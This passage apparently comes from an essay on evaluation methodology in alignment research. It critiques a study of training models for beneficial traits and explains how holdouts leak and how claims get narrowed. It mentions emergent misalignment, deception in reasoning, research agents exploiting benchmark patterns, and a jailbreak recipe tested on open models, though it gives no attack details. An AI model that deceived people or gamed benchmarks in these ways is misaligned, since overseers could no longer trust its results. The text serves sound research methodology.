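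Research on the opposite effect, emergent misalignment, gives some idea of how far a change of domain takes a holdout from the training data. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that this spread depended more on the task than on the domain. Models trained to be bad tutors misbehaved more when tutoring, whatever the subject, than models trained to write bad critiques did. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), the effect weakened as prompts lay farther from the training data in the model's internal representations. If good behaviour spreads in the same way, a holdout that changes only the domain is fairly close to the training data. The large gain on coding tasks is still evidence that the effect of the health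 training extended beyond medical conversation.

The source of the prompts also matters. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations use data from real users. The model trained on all 12 domains beat the baseline on 14 of those 16, and its average gain across the 16 was 3.6 percentage points. The average gain over all 53 was 9.1 points, which implies about 11.5 points for the other 37. A claim about benefits to users should rest on the 3.6-point gain.

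Some of the improvement came from refusals. The refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore repeated 20 comparisons using only prompts that both models answered. The trained model did better on 19, with an average gain of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. But seven of the 20 evaluations test the trained traits on conversations like those in training. In the published scores, the average gain is 0.20 on those seven and 0.06 on the other 13. For deception in written reasoning, the gain disappears. Refusals can't explain the whole improvement, but this check supports a smaller effect outside the training distribution than the overall average of 0.11.

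The researchers report scores from the final training step, so they didn't pick the step with the best scores. A reviewer should still ask how they chose the 19 evaluations for the health-only test. In a blog post about the paper, Jagadeesh and colleagues write that the health result surprised them at first and "partly inspired this work". If the idea came from some of the same evaluations, their scores are weaker evidence for it. New evaluations from people outside the project would remove this doubt.

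As a strong control, the researchers trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness. That model showed no significant improvement on any of ten representative evaluations, while the model rewarded for beneficial traits improved significantly on seven. The conversations alone therefore don't explain the gains, and the reward seems to matter.

The largest gap concerns the target model, because all the training comparisons use OpenAI models. The error bars cover variation between test samples, so they don't show how much the results would differ in a second training run. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. The effects of beneficial training could vary as much between models. A wider test could follow *Not All Misalignment Is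 Alike* (2026), which applies one procedure to eight open models and 13 training datasets, with matched harmless controls. Jagadeesh and colleagues also call for tests on more model families.

They are similarly careful about persistence. Their trained model resisted later harmful fine-tuning better than a comparison model that had received no RL, but they acknowledge that ordinary RL might have the same effect.

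The evidence supports the claim that rewarding beneficial traits in 5% of the RL data improved an OpenAI model's results on most of a large and varied set of evaluations, and that health conversations alone improved results on most of the 19 evaluations from other domains. The method has not been tested on other developers' models or on later models.

### How a holdout gets nearer than it looks

A holdout can start out closer to the development set than its label suggests, or become closer as researchers use it. These two problems leave different signs.

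| Cause | How it shows up | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated scoring | The paper reports many submissions or tuning rounds, and scores fall on a new sample | Keep a sealed set and score the frozen method on it once |
| Public benchmark in pretraining data | The untreated model can complete test items from memory, or does better on older items than on equally hard new ones | Write new items after the model's training cut-off |
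| Public benchmark in an agent's literature search | The search log contains the benchmark or papers about it | Block those pages, or test on an unpublished benchmark |
| Shared templates | The two sets look alike once someone removes the topic words | Get prompts from other writers and other tools |
| Shared grader | The result changes under a different grader | Use a second grader, and have people check a sample |
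| New random seeds from the same generator | Scores hardly change from one draw to the next | Change how the generator works, or use outside data |

Researchers can score against a holdout repeatedly without anyone seeing a test item, as in the April 2026 study, so the paper should report the number of submissions.

Public benchmarks are harder to control. For the April study, Anthropic made sure that models couldn't solve the datasets just by memorising pretraining data, and removed patterns that agents might exploit, but agents still found some. An agent that searches the literature, as those in Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* did, can benefit without copying any items, because it can learn what to train against from a paper that lists a benchmark's types of attack.

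Search logs can reveal this, but reading them is slow. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes runs at the research organisation Arcadia Impact that each produced a couple of hundred code submissions full of jargon. Researchers who looked through them often formed wrong impressions. It is better to start by searching the logs automatically for benchmark names and distinctive phrases from the test items.

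Shared templates are common when researchers generate their own data. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) train a guard that checks whether an AI agent's actions comply with rules, such as a limit on the size of transfers. Their out-of-domain test uses scenarios from groups that were absent from training. They state that it uses the same simulated environment, ten families of rules and construction process as the training data. The test can support a claim about new scenarios. To support a claim about new kinds of rule, they could train on eight families and test on the other two.

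A holdout that changes only the random seeds differs even less from the training set. In the simulated economies that Fernández Salguero examined, a central planner's average loss was 0.102 in the training worlds and 0.110 in the holdout worlds. The planner also came out ahead of the simulated market over another hundred worlds from the same code. But in a representative world, 40.7% of sectors had no firm assigned, which put the market at a disadvantage from the start. The same code assigns the firms in every world, so drawing more worlds could not correct this.

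### When a far holdout fails

Suppose the jailbreak team's frozen recipe passes on five of its seven sealed models and fails on the two largest. Whether this refutes the claim depends on its wording. Under the grading rules in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026), one sound counterexample defeats a claim that something always works. A claim that it generally works requires evidence about how common the failures are.

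The team claimed that its recipe works on current open chat models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and allowed for no exceptions, so the two failures refute the claim. The results also give little support to the weaker claim that the recipe works on most of these models. Even if the seven results are independent, five passes give a 95% lower limit of only 34% for the share of models on which it works.

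The team then notices that both models that failed have more than 10 billion parameters, and it changes the claim to "models with up to 10 billion". All five tested models in the new range passed, but the team chose that range to fit the models that passed. The record would be perfect whether or not size had anything to do with the failures, so using those five results as evidence for the new claim is circular.

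New models can test the narrower claim without this circularity. Suppose size is irrelevant and the recipe has a 5/7 chance of working on any given model. The five old models would still all have passed, because the team selected them for passing. But the chance that ten new models with up to 10 billion parameters would all pass is (5/7)^10, or about 3%. Ten passes would therefore be evidence for the narrower claim, and a few failures would count against it.

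The team should draw the new models at random from the untested ones on its list of 40. It can reuse the prompts, unless it studied the responses to them when looking for an explanation. It should also test some new models above 10 billion parameters. If the recipe works on those, size was probably the wrong explanation, and the two models it failed on may have something else in common, such as their family.

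To narrow a claim openly, the team states in the abstract the original claim, the two failures and the fact that it chose the new limit afterwards. If the team can't run another test, it can still publish the pattern as a hypothesis about size. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) is a good example of the wording. In its answers to a conference checklist, it limits its claims to the 14 models tested, notes that they come from only seven families, and includes the failures on held-out material. By the same standard, Kim and Han's result for the four families where their probes worked needs a test on new models and a way to tell in advance which models the result covers.

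A team can't keep narrowing a claim and retesting it until it passes. With only five new models per round, a recipe that works on 5/7 of models regardless of the boundary would pass a round by luck 19% of the time. Over three independent rounds, the chance of at least one such pass is 46%. The team should decide beforehand how many rounds it will allow, and one is a reasonable limit.

Sometimes it is better to drop the method than to narrow the claim. If the team can't find a condition that users can check before applying the method, the narrower claim amounts to saying that the method works on the models where it works. The narrower claim may also cover too few models to be useful, for instance if it excludes every model that people still download.
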